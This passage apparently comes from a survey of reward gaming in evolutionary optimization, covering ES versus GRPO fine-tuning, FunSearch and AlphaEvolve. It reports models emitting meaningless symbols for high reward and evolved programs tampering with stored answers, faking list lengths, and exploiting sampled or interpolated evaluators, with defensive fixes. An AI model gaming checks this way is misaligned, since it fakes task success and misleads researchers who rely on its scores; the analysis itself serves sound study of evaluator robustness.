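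The table shows the settings with a mean reward above 0.85, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in length and 0 is a miss by 2,000 characters.

| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Sometimes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Sometimes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None |
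| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None |

Qiu and colleagues don't say how many runs "sometimes" refers to. They left the gaming models out of the averages, but both affected rows still have a spread, which requires at least two runs, so probably one or two of the four runs gamed in each setting. Leaving those runs out may also be why GRPO without a penalty appears to have stayed closer to the original model than GRPO with one.

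None of the twelve evolution strategies runs showed gaming. This is suggestive, but a method that games in one run out of ten would still produce twelve clean runs 28% of the time. Qiu and colleagues also measured outcomes by reward and KL divergence, neither of which shows whether a short answer is correct. A model that had learned to give brief wrong answers in plain words might not have counted as gaming.

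### Whether a cloud of models is harder to game

Qiu and colleagues' main explanation is that evolution strategies optimize a distribution of models, while reinforcement learning optimizes one. The quantity that evolution strategies push up is the average score of the noisy copies,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[R(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\big].$$

Suppose a model that games the reward scores 1.0, but slight changes to its weights break the trick and lower its score to 0.2. An honest model scores 0.9 with or without such changes. Reinforcement learning selects the gaming model, while evolution strategies select the honest one.

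The argument works only if noise in the weights easily disrupts gaming. In runs by Hoy and colleagues on a model with 4 billion weights, GRPO's whole update for Countdown had length 1.0. Their noise scale $\sigma$ was 0.0015, which puts each noisy copy about 95 units from its parent ($\sigma$ times the square root of the number of weights). A trick that GRPO can learn in a step of length 1 would therefore have to keep working under noise about 95 times as long. It might well keep working, because random noise spread over 4 billion directions barely moves the model along any one of them. The model's ordinary abilities evidently survive the noise, since otherwise all the copies would score badly.

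Some tricks may withstand noise in the weights better than honest behavior does. A model that prints the same few symbols for every question doesn't need to know anything about the subject, so noise has less to damage. If the trick is more robust, averaging over noisy copies of the model favors it. Adding noise to a GRPO model that games its reward, then checking whether it still prints the symbols, could test this, but Qiu and colleagues don't report doing so. They offer a related hypothesis, that noise in the weights smooths a jagged reward, and acknowledge that they don't yet have direct evidence for it.

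They also suggest that random token choice makes a trick easier to find, and this explanation seems more convincing for this experiment. With two questions, 30 answers each and 1,000 rounds, GRPO generates about 60,000 answers. If each answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being nonsense, about 60 will be, and each earns a high reward that makes the next more likely. In evolution strategies, a noisy copy of the model always writes its most likely token, so it produces the same nonsense only if the noise happens to make a symbol the most likely token, and the search may never have found the trick.

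Either way, the protection would come from Gaussian noise in the weights. A search over text has no equivalent of this noise, whether it evolves programs or the written strategies that *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compares with reinforcement learning.

### Weaker optimization, smaller changes or an easy task

Gaming tends to appear when optimization is strong, so a method that optimizes less would look safer. *Better Call Reward* (2026) recounts the standard result, from Gao and colleagues in 2022, that as reinforcement learning moves a model away from its starting point, true quality rises and then falls while the measured reward keeps climbing. GRPO fit this pattern in the conciseness experiment. At low learning rates, its rewards stayed close to the original model's, and the settings where it gamed the reward combined the highest learning rate tested with little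 or no penalty.

Qiu and colleagues reply that evolution strategies (ES) reached a comparable reward without gaming. But the comparison is only with GRPO runs that didn't game the reward, because the averages exclude the runs that did. A model that answers everything with a few symbols should score close to 1. The best ES setting averaged 0.919, or about 160 characters too many or too few per answer. A few very long answers may account for much of that, since most scores clustered near 1, but the reward could still have risen. A fairer test would continue the ES runs until they scored as high as the gaming models.

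Work on scaling up the method could provide one. Hoy and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, by Korotyshova's and Sarkar's teams, that reduce the computing resources evolution strategies need by restricting the noise to a compact form. Cho and Han, in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trace the need for about 30 copies largely to right-or-wrong rewards and how they are normalized. When copies get the same number of problems right, their rewards don't differ, so the update has no basis for favoring one over another. With a finer-grained reward, the method can succeed with $N = 1$. Using fewer resources per round would allow longer runs and larger populations, and so stronger optimization against a flawed reward.

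Another possibility is that evolution strategies changed the model's behavior less, so it went on writing words. The KL divergence partly supports this. It was 0.274 at the smaller noise scale, well below any GRPO setting, but 0.813 at the larger one, about the same as in the clean GRPO runs without a penalty, and there was still no gaming.

Small changes in behavior did not come from small changes in the weights. On Countdown, Hoy and colleagues measured an update of length 87 for evolution strategies, against 1.0 for GRPO. Nearly all of that is aimless drift. If the reward had no effect whatever, the expected squared distance after $T$ rounds in a model with $d$ weights would be

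$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\theta_T-\theta_0\rVert^2 = \frac{\alpha^2 T d}{N}.$$

With their values of $\alpha = 0.00075$, $T = 100$, $d = 4$ billion and $N = 30$, the distance is 87. The useful part of the movement is tiny by comparison, but enough to learn the task.

The direction of the update may matter more than its size. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that the direction of the weight updates shifted much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. Confining the updates to directions taken from clean training delayed the hacking. Their experiments used only reinforcement learning on math problems, so they don't show whether drift in random directions is harmless.

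The task was also unusually easy to do honestly. The model could already add 3 and 5, so it could score well just by leaving out the explanation. On a hard programming task, where the model can rarely solve the problem but can easily pass the tests by cheating, a search might find the cheat before a real solution. Selecting for high scores, as evolution strategies do, gives no general protection against this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that merely keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate a model on an evaluator's mistakes. No independent team appears to have published a replication of the conciseness experiment or a version with a harder task.

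### Forgetting

Follow-up work has paid more attention to the abilities a model loses during training. Abdi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on Countdown with evolution strategies. It stopped improving at Countdown after about 200 rounds, but its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, kept falling and ended roughly 10% below its best. The HellaSwag score stayed level under GRPO. Hoy and colleagues trained one model on four tasks in turn. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose slightly with GRPO. Its instruction-following score rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 points with GRPO.

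The drift formula suggests that forgetting occurs because weights that don't affect the reward drift at random, and some of those weights matter for other tasks. The drift grows with every round, even after the task score has leveled off. Larger populations should reduce it, since $N$ is in the denominator, and so should stopping early. Hoy and colleagues saw sharp losses on earlier tasks with 300 rounds per task but little loss with 100. Qiu and colleagues list forgetting as a problem for future work on their conference poster.

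As with merging, selection doesn't protect an ability that the score leaves out. Qiu's paper claims that models fine-tuned with evolution strategies are less likely to lose their ethical guardrails because the method is less prone to gaming the reward. But a model can lose its guardrails without gaming anything, if the weights behind its refusals drift while the reward measures only arithmetic. Abdi's and Hoy's teams tested knowledge and instruction-following but not refusals, so it is unknown whether safety training fades in the same way.

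## FunSearch

FunSearch is an evolutionary search over short computer programs. A language model writes the programs, and its weights never change, so selection acts only on the code. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, used FunSearch to find a mathematical object larger than any previously known of its kind. They also saw it produce programs that raised their scores by tampering with the scoring.

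### The cap set problem

A cap set is a set of points in a grid with no three on a line. The grid has $n$ dimensions, every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, and lines wrap around the edges. Three different points $x$, $y$ and $z$ lie on a line exactly when

$$x + y + z \equiv 0 \pmod 3$$

in every coordinate. The problem is to find the largest cap set for a given $n$.

In two dimensions the grid has nine points, and (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set of size 4. Any fifth point would complete a line. For example, (0,2) forms a line with (0,0) and (0,1). The point (2,2) forms a line with (0,0) and (1,1). It also forms one with (0,1) and (1,0) that wraps around the edge of the grid, because the three points add up to (3,3).

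The problem quickly gets harder as dimensions are added. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2025) estimates that there are roughly $10^{760}$ combinations to consider. Before FunSearch, the largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points and was built by combining smaller cap sets in a complicated way.

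### A fixed skeleton and one evolved function

FunSearch evolves only one function in a larger program. The researchers wrote the rest, called the skeleton, and it stays fixed during the search. For cap sets it works as follows:

1. The evolved function, called `priority`, gives every point in the grid a number.
2. The skeleton sorts the points by that number, highest first, and goes down the list. It adds each point to the set unless the point would complete a line.
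3. An evaluation function checks that the result is a cap set and returns its size as the score.

The first version of `priority` returns 0 for every point. If the points are in ordinary counting order, the skeleton keeps only the points that use two of the three digits, which gives a cap set of $2^8 = 256$ points in eight dimensions. The search has to find an ordering that does better.

The mutation operator was Codey, a Google language model trained on code. Its prompt contained two earlier versions of the function, the lower-scoring one first, and then the opening line of a third version for the model to complete. The prompt left out the functions that build and score the set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think the model used little information about the problem and served mainly as a source of varied, valid code with an occasional interesting idea.

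The evaluator gives each new cap set program 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory. It discards programs that crash, exceed either limit, return an invalid set, or call an earlier version instead of replacing it.

The archive consists of ten separate subpopulations, or islands. To build a prompt, FunSearch picks an island at random and groups its programs by their scores on the test inputs. It then draws group $i$, with score $s_i$, with probability

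$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}.$$

The temperature $T$ starts at 0.1 and falls toward zero as the island fills up, then resets. If the score is the size of a cap set, a group one point ahead of another is about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) times as likely to supply a parent, even at the starting temperature. Within a group, shorter programs are more likely to be chosen.

Selection pressure within each island is severe, so much of the diversity has to come from having several islands. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the top program from a surviving island.

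### Results for cap sets and bin packing

FunSearch matched the best known cap sets in three to seven dimensions and found one with 512 points in eight dimensions. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512, according to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that their results took around a million samples. Another search, for a related kind of set, took about two million programs, and they estimate that reproducing it with an open model would cost $800 to $1,400. The winning function came from a long sequence of proposals and selections. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) points out that the language model did not simply write it when asked.

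The language model still mattered. In the two-million-program search, the team also tried replacing it with hand-tuned random edits to the code. After more than 50 million programs, that version was still at least 240 vectors short of the target, a set of 3,003. The full FunSearch system reached the target in two of five runs, but in none of five runs without the islands and none of five without the fixed skeleton.

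Ellenberg, a mathematician on the original team, later worked on a version that other mathematicians could run cheaply. He and his colleagues tried seven newer language models, with eight short runs each, and the largest cap set they found had 448 points. They warn that newer models may have seen the record-breaking program in training, but evidently none could reproduce it in eight short runs. As of March 2025, Ellenberg and his colleagues still gave 512 as the best known size.

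The second main test was online bin packing, the item-by-item packing task described earlier. The evolved function scores every bin with room for the item, and the skeleton puts the item in the highest-scoring bin. Because the function only scores bins, it can't succeed by returning an empty list. The table shows how many extra bins each rule used relative to a lower bound on the number needed.

| Rule | 120 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items | 100,000 items |
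|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit (first bin with room) | 6.42% | 5.23% | 4.23% | 4.00% |
| Best fit (fullest bin with room) | 5.81% | 4.94% | 3.98% | 3.79% |
| FunSearch | 5.30% | 2.47% | 0.68% | 0.03% |

The data in the first two columns come from a standard benchmark, and the data in the last two come from simulated items with sizes typical of scheduling problems. FunSearch evolved a separate rule for each kind of data using only instances with 120 or 5,000 items, and its advantage carried over to larger instances.

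A common strategy among the evolved rules is to put an item in the fullest bin only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise to choose a bin that will have more space left. The smallest item in the benchmark has size 20, so a gap of 18 or 19 can never be filled, and the best-fit heuristic leaves many such gaps.

### Checking the 512 points

The cap set is a genuine solution, and nobody has to trust FunSearch to establish that. For any two points $x$ and $y$, exactly one third point completes their line, namely $-(x+y)$ modulo 3. A set of 512 points has 130,816 pairs. A short program can compute the third point for each pair and look for it in the set, which takes an ordinary computer a moment. If it never finds one, the set is a cap set, and the maximum in eight dimensions is at least 512. (It could be higher. The check says nothing about that.)

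Even a useless evolved function gives a valid cap set, though a smaller one, because the skeleton skips any point that would complete a line. Ellenberg and colleagues call this arrangement "hard-soft" and think FunSearch is most useful when a rigorous procedure constrains an imprecise program.

The researchers also noticed that the first 128 points the program had added contained no zeros. From this they worked out that the set consists of four blocks of 128 points, each with its own rule, and wrote a program that lists the points directly, without using the evolved function.

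The guarantee is weaker for bin packing. A computer can count the bins in a packing exactly, but the claim that a rule is better in general rests on test data. The team tested the rules on new instances and, in one analysis, excluded functions that explicitly used the number of bins, because such functions might not generalize to instances of another size.

There is more disagreement about how important the results are. Google DeepMind's announcement, *FunSearch* (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023), presented them as the first discoveries on open mathematical problems made with language models. In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, Davis (2024) called the excitement unwarranted and the contribution to mathematics not unusually great. His criticism concerns the value of the discovery, not the validity of the 512-point set.

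### A symmetry in the evolved code

The other cap set result depended on people reading the programs. Mathematicians also study how fast the largest cap set grows with the number of dimensions. If $c_n$ is its size in $n$ dimensions, the growth rate, called the capacity, is

$$C = \sup_n c_n^{1/n}.$$

The 512-point set doesn't improve the lower bound, because $512^{1/8}$ is about 2.18 and the best bound was already 2.2180. Better bounds come from admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found a full admissible set with vectors of length 12, which raised the bound to 2.2184.

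The researchers then looked at the function that had produced it. They also ran a second search for a version that was easier to interpret, subtracting a tiny penalty from the score for every high-priority vector the skeleton had to leave out. The resulting function was longer, but its pattern was clearer. It used only the remainder of each position number after division by 4, and it compared a position only with those four or eight places away.

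The 12 positions therefore fell into four groups of three, such as 0, 4 and 8. Rotating the values within a group left the priority unchanged. The researchers checked the whole set and found that it had the same symmetry. The check was necessary because the skeleton might have accepted one vector and rejected its rotated copy, even though both had the same priority.

The researchers guessed that larger symmetric sets might exist and rewrote the skeleton to build only those, which made the search much smaller. There are about 14.3 million possible vectors of length 15, but the symmetric version ranks at most $7^5 = 16{,}807$ building blocks, because seven patterns are enough to describe each group of three positions. The narrower search raised the lower bound to 2.2194, and then to 2.2202 with vectors of length 24. That was the largest improvement in 20 years, though still far from the upper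 bound of 2.756.

Fewer than 1% of the full admissible sets of length 12 have this symmetry, yet all three runs that found a full set found a symmetric one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute this to the search's bias toward short programs and the model's tendency to write human-like code. The pattern would have been harder to spot in a list of vectors with the same score.

### Programs that tampered with the scoring

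Alex Novikov, one of the lead researchers, described FunSearch's gaming in an account for Dharna and colleagues. He lists several behaviors that the team saw over time:

- Some programs changed their input arguments or global variables, which other parts of the program also use. In a packing task, a function with access to the record of remaining space could make full bins look empty. (The published packing skeleton prevents this by handing the function a copy.)
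- Some returned the wrong type of output, such as complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones. If that code squared an error to get a penalty, an imaginary error would turn the penalty into a bonus.
- Some produced outputs that triggered edge cases in the scoring code, such as vectors that were all identical. A careless cap set checker that looked only for three different points on a line, and counted repeats toward the size, would give a thousand copies of one point a score of 1,000.
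- Some called functions in imported libraries after guessing what they did from their names.

In the most striking case, the task was to match a stored correct answer. The evolved program found that answer in memory and changed it to something easier to match. The earlier repair program did much the same when it deleted the files holding the correct output.

Novikov gives no frequencies and does not connect these behaviors to particular tasks, dates or language models. Dharna and colleagues had also asked researchers for surprising stories, so the list shows that these behaviors can happen but not how often they do. Novikov thinks searches over executable code are particularly prone to gaming, probably more than searches over restricted kinds of objects, because code can interfere with the environment that runs it.

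One system thus produced both a mathematical discovery and a range of exploits, which differed in what their scores depended on. The cap set result rests on an exact property of the output, which anyone can check on a separate computer. The altered answer earned its score only because the program could access what it was being compared with.

Even an exact test can be defeated if the candidate function can alter the code that performs it. In the published design, the evolved function and the cap set check run inside the same sandboxed program, and the evaluator takes the number that program returns as the score. The sandbox blocks internet access and limits time and memory, but these restrictions alone would not stop a function from replacing the check with one that always returns 10,000. Selection would then overwhelmingly favor that function on its island, and the four-hour resets could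 copy it to other islands. A researcher who asked to see the 10,000 points would discover that the score was false, but only after the search had wasted its computing time.

Running the check in a separate process, on a copy of the output, would stop a program from changing the check or the stored answer. An incomplete check would still accept the thousand identical points. Rejecting them requires a correct definition of the task, including the rule that the points must be different.

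The fixed skeleton helps with both problems by limiting what the language model may write. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a study of similar searches on systems software, found that gaming was more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited edits. But the skeleton does not limit what the model's function does when it runs, so the version by Ellenberg and colleagues also screens code for dangerous operations, such as calls to the operating system's command line, before running it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that gaming remains a frequent problem in experiments with FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve.

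## AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, runs the same loop but evolves whole files of code instead of one short function. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues introduced it in May 2025 in the white paper *AlphaEvolve*. Mathematicians have since used it to improve several records, and they also report that it often exploits flaws in their evaluators. As with FunSearch, selection acts on the programs and does not change the language models' weights.

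### What changed from FunSearch

A user gives AlphaEvolve a plain-language description of the problem, a starting program (usually a naive one), and an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. The language model then proposes edits to the program but, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, cannot edit the evaluation function. The table follows a comparison from the white paper that Georgiev and colleagues reprint.

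| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function | A whole file |
| Length of evolved code | Up to 10–20 lines | Up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Time to score a program | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialized chips |
| Programs sampled | Millions | Thousands |
| Language models | Small; larger ones bring no benefit | Stronger ones help |
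| Prompt | Earlier programs only | Detailed context and feedback |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

Cheaper models are sometimes better value than stronger ones. Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost about 15 times less per unit of input and 30 times less per unit of output, using an inequality about how much a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but still cost far less overall, and it beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it missed the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheap ones, perhaps because a weaker model's odd suggestions add variety.

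### The white paper's results and their later history

The white paper's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. Many of its other results were small improvements to numerical records in mathematics. The table shows four for which Georgiev and colleagues give a history.

| Quantity | Before | White paper | Later |
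|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 | – |
| Autocorrelation constant (higher is better) | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.961 |
| Sums-and-differences exponent (higher is better) | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1731 |
| Uncertainty-principle constant (lower is better) | 0.3283 | 0.3521 | 0.3102 |

The autocorrelation constant measures how closely a function's overlap with itself can resemble a flat block. Boyer and Li independently used gradient-based methods to raise the constant's known lower bound to 0.9016. Georgiev's team then ran AlphaEvolve for longer. The search also arrived at gradient-based methods, added some tricks and raised the bound to 0.961 with a function made of 50,000 steps.

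The sums-and-differences exponent concerns how large a set of differences can be when the corresponding set of sums is small. Mathematicians beat AlphaEvolve on this problem by returning to methods closer to the older, hand-built constructions.

The uncertainty-principle result was not a record. AlphaEvolve refined an older construction, which gave 0.353, but a different approach had already reached 0.3283 (lower is better). AlphaEvolve later used that approach to reach 0.3216, still worse than an unpublished 0.3102 by other researchers.

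Other researchers also refined the white paper's packings of circles in a square, and Johann Schellhorn improved its packings of 11 and 12 hexagons inside a larger hexagon. He noticed that AlphaEvolve had left the arrangement slightly asymmetric, where a person would probably have made it symmetric.

### Sixty-seven problems and two ways to use the search

In a November 2025 paper, Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it in several. The researchers set out to report every problem they tried, including failures and brief attempts, so the paper is a fairer record than a list of successes. They do not report how many runs exploited flaws in their evaluators.

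Most of the work used "search mode", in which each evolved program is itself a search method. The evaluator runs the program for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and gives it the score of the best object it finds. Calling a language model takes far more compute than checking one mathematical object, so asking the model for one object at a time is wasteful. In search mode, one call can lead to millions of trials, which helps explain why thousands of calls are enough.

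Each program starts from the best object found so far, so the search selects for programs that can improve that object. Selection tends to favor programs that explore widely early on and ones that make fine adjustments later. The final object may come from a long chain of such programs and be hard to explain, but anyone can still check it.

AlphaEvolve found 112 points on a 64 × 64 grid such that no three form an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found 110 and suspected that 112 were possible, but months of attempts had failed. Georgiev's team advised AlphaEvolve to look for nearly symmetric sets with most points close to the edge, and it succeeded after a few days.

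In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve instead searches for one program that works at every size $n$, and the program's score is averaged over a range of sizes. The team used this mode to search finite grids for small sets of points that contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve produced a new construction that appeared to work for infinitely many grid sizes, although the evaluator could test only some. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived a proof and a formula for the set's size. AlphaProof, another Google system, translated the proof into a form that a proof-checking program could verify. The four-dimensional proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

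Advice from the user made a large difference. In one problem, AlphaEvolve had to write a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which certain sums of evenly spaced terms never exceed 2 in size. It reached a length of 200 unaided and 380 after a hint about the sequence's structure. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms.

### An area smaller than the minimum

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the problem setup instead of finding genuine solutions. They mention evaluators that relied on cheap, unreliable language models and evaluators that checked a condition only at separate points instead of across a whole range, as in a problem about triangles in graphs.

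A graph is a set of points, some pairs of which are joined by edges. Its edge density $\rho$ is the share of all pairs that are joined, and its triangle density is the share of all triples in which every pair is joined. The problem is to find the lowest possible triangle density, $C(\rho)$, at each edge density. For very large graphs, $C(1/2) = 0$, because one can split the points into two equal groups and join every point to all the points in the other group and none in its own. Three equal groups give $C(2/3) = 2/9$. Alexander Razborov had already proved a formula for $C(\rho)$, so the team could check AlphaEvolve's answer against it.

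Each evolved program returned 100 lists of numbers, each describing a graph. The evaluator calculated the two densities for every graph, plotted each pair as a point and joined neighboring points with straight lines. The score was the area under the lines, and lower was better.

AlphaEvolve soon produced an area smaller than the area under Razborov's curve, which is impossible for a valid answer. The curve is made of arcs that bulge upward, so a straight line between two points on the same arc passes below it. For example, the line between the points for two and three equal groups has a height of $1/9$, or about 0.111, at its midpoint, $\rho = 7/12$, while Razborov's formula gives about 0.119 there. The evaluator was giving credit for a graph with fewer triangles than any graph of that density can have.

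All the plotted points came from real graphs. The error came entirely from the straight lines drawn between them, and the search had selected programs that placed the points where those lines cut off the most area. The prompt did not say what the lists of numbers represented, so it gave the model little indication that these scores were invalid.

To repair the score, the team used a bound that holds between the points as well. For any two edge densities $\rho \le \rho'$,

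$$C(\rho) \le C(\rho') \le C(\rho) + 3(\rho' - \rho).$$

Removing edges never creates triangles, and adding a few edges creates only a limited number. The curve therefore can't rise above a horizontal line drawn to the left from each graph's point, or above a line of slope 3 drawn to the right from it.

In the example, the three-group graph now gives an upper bound of 0.222 at $\rho = 7/12$, and the two-group graph gives $3 \times 1/12 = 0.25$. The evaluator uses the smaller bound, which is above the true value of 0.119. A program can lower this bound only by supplying a real graph with a density near 7/12. With this score, the search converged on the correct curve.

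The team caught the error because they knew the right answer. On an open problem, they could have mistaken an area slightly below the true minimum for a discovery.

### Passing a check at every sample point

The same weakness affects any condition that must hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

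$$f(x) = (x - 0.4)(x - 0.5)$$

passes. It is zero at 0.4 and 0.5 and positive at the other nine points. At 0.45, however, it equals −0.0025. Multiplying the function by 1,000 makes it −2.5 there, and it still passes. A finer grid doesn't solve the problem, because a program can move the dip into whatever gap remains. If dipping below zero improves the score, the search will favor programs that do so.

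An exact check uses algebra instead of samples. The function expands to $x^2 - 0.9x + 0.2$. Its discriminant, calculated with fractions to avoid rounding, is $81/100 - 80/100 = 1/100$. This is positive, so the function crosses zero twice and is negative in between.

Interval arithmetic works for more complicated functions by calculating the range of values a function could take over a whole stretch of inputs. For $x$ between 0.44 and 0.46, the first factor lies between 0.04 and 0.06 and the second between −0.06 and −0.04. Their product must lie between −0.0036 and −0.0016, which proves a violation. To accept a function, the evaluator has to cover all inputs from 0 to 1 with stretches on which the lowest possible value is at least zero.

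A limit on the slope can also make the original grid a reliable check, much as it did in the triangle problem. The slope of $f$ never exceeds 1.1 in size on this range, and no input is more than 0.05 from a sample point. A value of at least $1.1 \times 0.05 = 0.055$ at every sample point would therefore guarantee that the function stays positive. Since $f$ is zero at two sample points, it fails this test.

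Better checks take longer, and a program in search mode calls the scoring function many times. For the uncertainty-principle problem, Georgiev and colleagues tried a fast evaluator they call leaky, which used rounded arithmetic, and a slower one that used exact fractions. For a related sphere-packing problem, they had to use exact fractions and extra precision. In another case, they used a coarse grid during the search and rechecked the results on a finer one. Rechecking afterward protects the published claim, but the search can still spend time improving invalid candidates.

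Restricting what a program may return can also help. On its first problem, the team let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the function's integrals numerically. Every time, AlphaEvolve eventually found a wildly irregular function that exploited the estimate and received an impossibly high score. The team would now allow only bounded functions made of steps of fixed width. The integral of such a function is a finite sum, so there is no estimate to exploit.

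An unexpected score can also be correct. Georgiev and his co-authors thought they knew which pairs of constants made an inequality about polynomials true, and ran AlphaEvolve to confirm it. In its results, more pairs appeared to work. When they examined the polynomials, they realized they had overlooked one of their own conditions, that the roots must add up to zero. They then conjectured two sharper inequalities, which another mathematician, Tang, later proved.

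### Eleven mathematicians and a critique agent

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) looks at how people outside Google cope with such flaws. Eleven mathematicians from universities in the US and Europe used AlphaEvolve for three months and ran more than 2,300 experiments on problems they chose. The study describes gaming as a frequent failure. It relies on interviews and messages and gives no rate, but several of its authors helped build AlphaEvolve, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

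One participant described a program that created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length, since Python lets a program choose the number that such a list reports as its length. In the three-dimensional sphere-touching problem, where the maximum is 12, a program could return 12 correctly placed spheres in a list that reports a length of 1,000. An evaluator that used the reported length as the score would find no overlaps among the 12 and award 1,000. Copying the items one at a time into an ordinary list before checking and counting them would close this loophole.

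The interface included a critique agent, a language model that reviewed an experiment before it started. Its prompt listed loopholes that the AlphaEvolve team had seen in earlier work, and it checked the setup for them. Users could also run the starting program and the evaluator in a short test and look at pictures of the output. A full experiment can take days and thousands of language model calls, so finding a flaw early saves time and computation.

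The critique agent caught common loopholes before a search began, and users said it helped them find flaws in their evaluators more quickly. Gaming was still common during the searches. One mathematician said that often, when an experiment seemed to be going well, "it was cheating." The researchers acknowledge that they have limited evidence that their support tools work, and they did not compare experiments with and without the critique agent.

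The agent may succeed only partly, because it looks for known loopholes, while the search tries thousands of programs and keeps whatever scores well. If the agent finds nine loopholes out of ten, a program that exploits the tenth may still take over the population.

The participants mostly dealt with this by trial and error. They ran short experiments, looked at the results, fixed the evaluator and started again before committing to runs of several days. They found pictures of the mathematical objects more useful than the programs, which could exceed 1,000 lines.

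Fixing an evaluator often involved a compromise. A score that rewards only complete solutions gives the search no direction, so users add partial credit, but partial credit can reward the wrong thing. Suppose the task is to fit two rods of length 1 into the shortest possible box, and the evaluator permits an overlap $d$ at a penalty of $\lambda d$. The score to minimize is

$$(2 - d) + \lambda d.$$

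If $\lambda = 0.5$, placing one rod entirely on top of the other gives 1.5, which beats the score of 2 for rods that don't overlap. If $\lambda = 2$, any overlap makes the score worse. Georgiev and colleagues designed the penalty in their packing problems so that even a locally optimal arrangement could not contain overlaps.

### New work in combinatorics

The study's participants have published several papers based on their experiments, including one by Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues on algebraic structures called Bruhat intervals. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) applies AlphaEvolve to three well-known open questions. One is the graph reconstruction conjecture, which holds that any graph with at least three points is determined by a collection of smaller graphs, one for each point. Each smaller graph is the original with that point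 deleted and no labels on the remaining points.

Bérczi evolved programs instead of asking for a proof. The programs try to rebuild a graph through a series of small corrections, each of which should reduce the remaining errors. The work led to explicit algorithms and new conjectures about which corrections are sufficient.

He ran about ten experiments on each question, each lasting from a few hours to two days. A typical run generated more than 5,000 candidates. He reports that several shorter runs were better than one long one because he could close loopholes and improve the test cases between runs. He warns that without a smooth score, the search tends to stall or exploit the evaluator.

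The labels on a graph's points are arbitrary, but a program might come to depend on them. To prevent this, Bérczi typically scored each program on several randomly relabeled versions of the same problem and kept the worst result, or something close to it:

$$\text{score} = \min_{1 \le t \le S} \text{score}(\text{version } t).$$

A program that succeeds completely on nine versions and fails completely on the tenth would average 0.9, but this rule gives it zero.

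### Overfitting and the Gemini probe search

Dependence on arbitrary labels is overfitting rather than gaming, because an overfitted program does the task on the cases the evaluator tests. A gaming program doesn't do the task even on those cases.

Georgiev and colleagues give an example of overfitting on a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task was to cover an $n \times n$ grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The prompt specified a method that worked at every size, but the evaluator tested only sizes that were perfect squares, such as 16 and 25. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares but inconsistent at other sizes. The tilings were valid and the scores were accurate. Testing a wider range of sizes would have addressed the problem, whereas the triangle evaluator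 needed a different formula.

Overfitting is a particular concern when the score comes from a sample of data, as it did when Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve a safety monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These monitors are probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. Probes can cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as asking another language model to judge the prompt.

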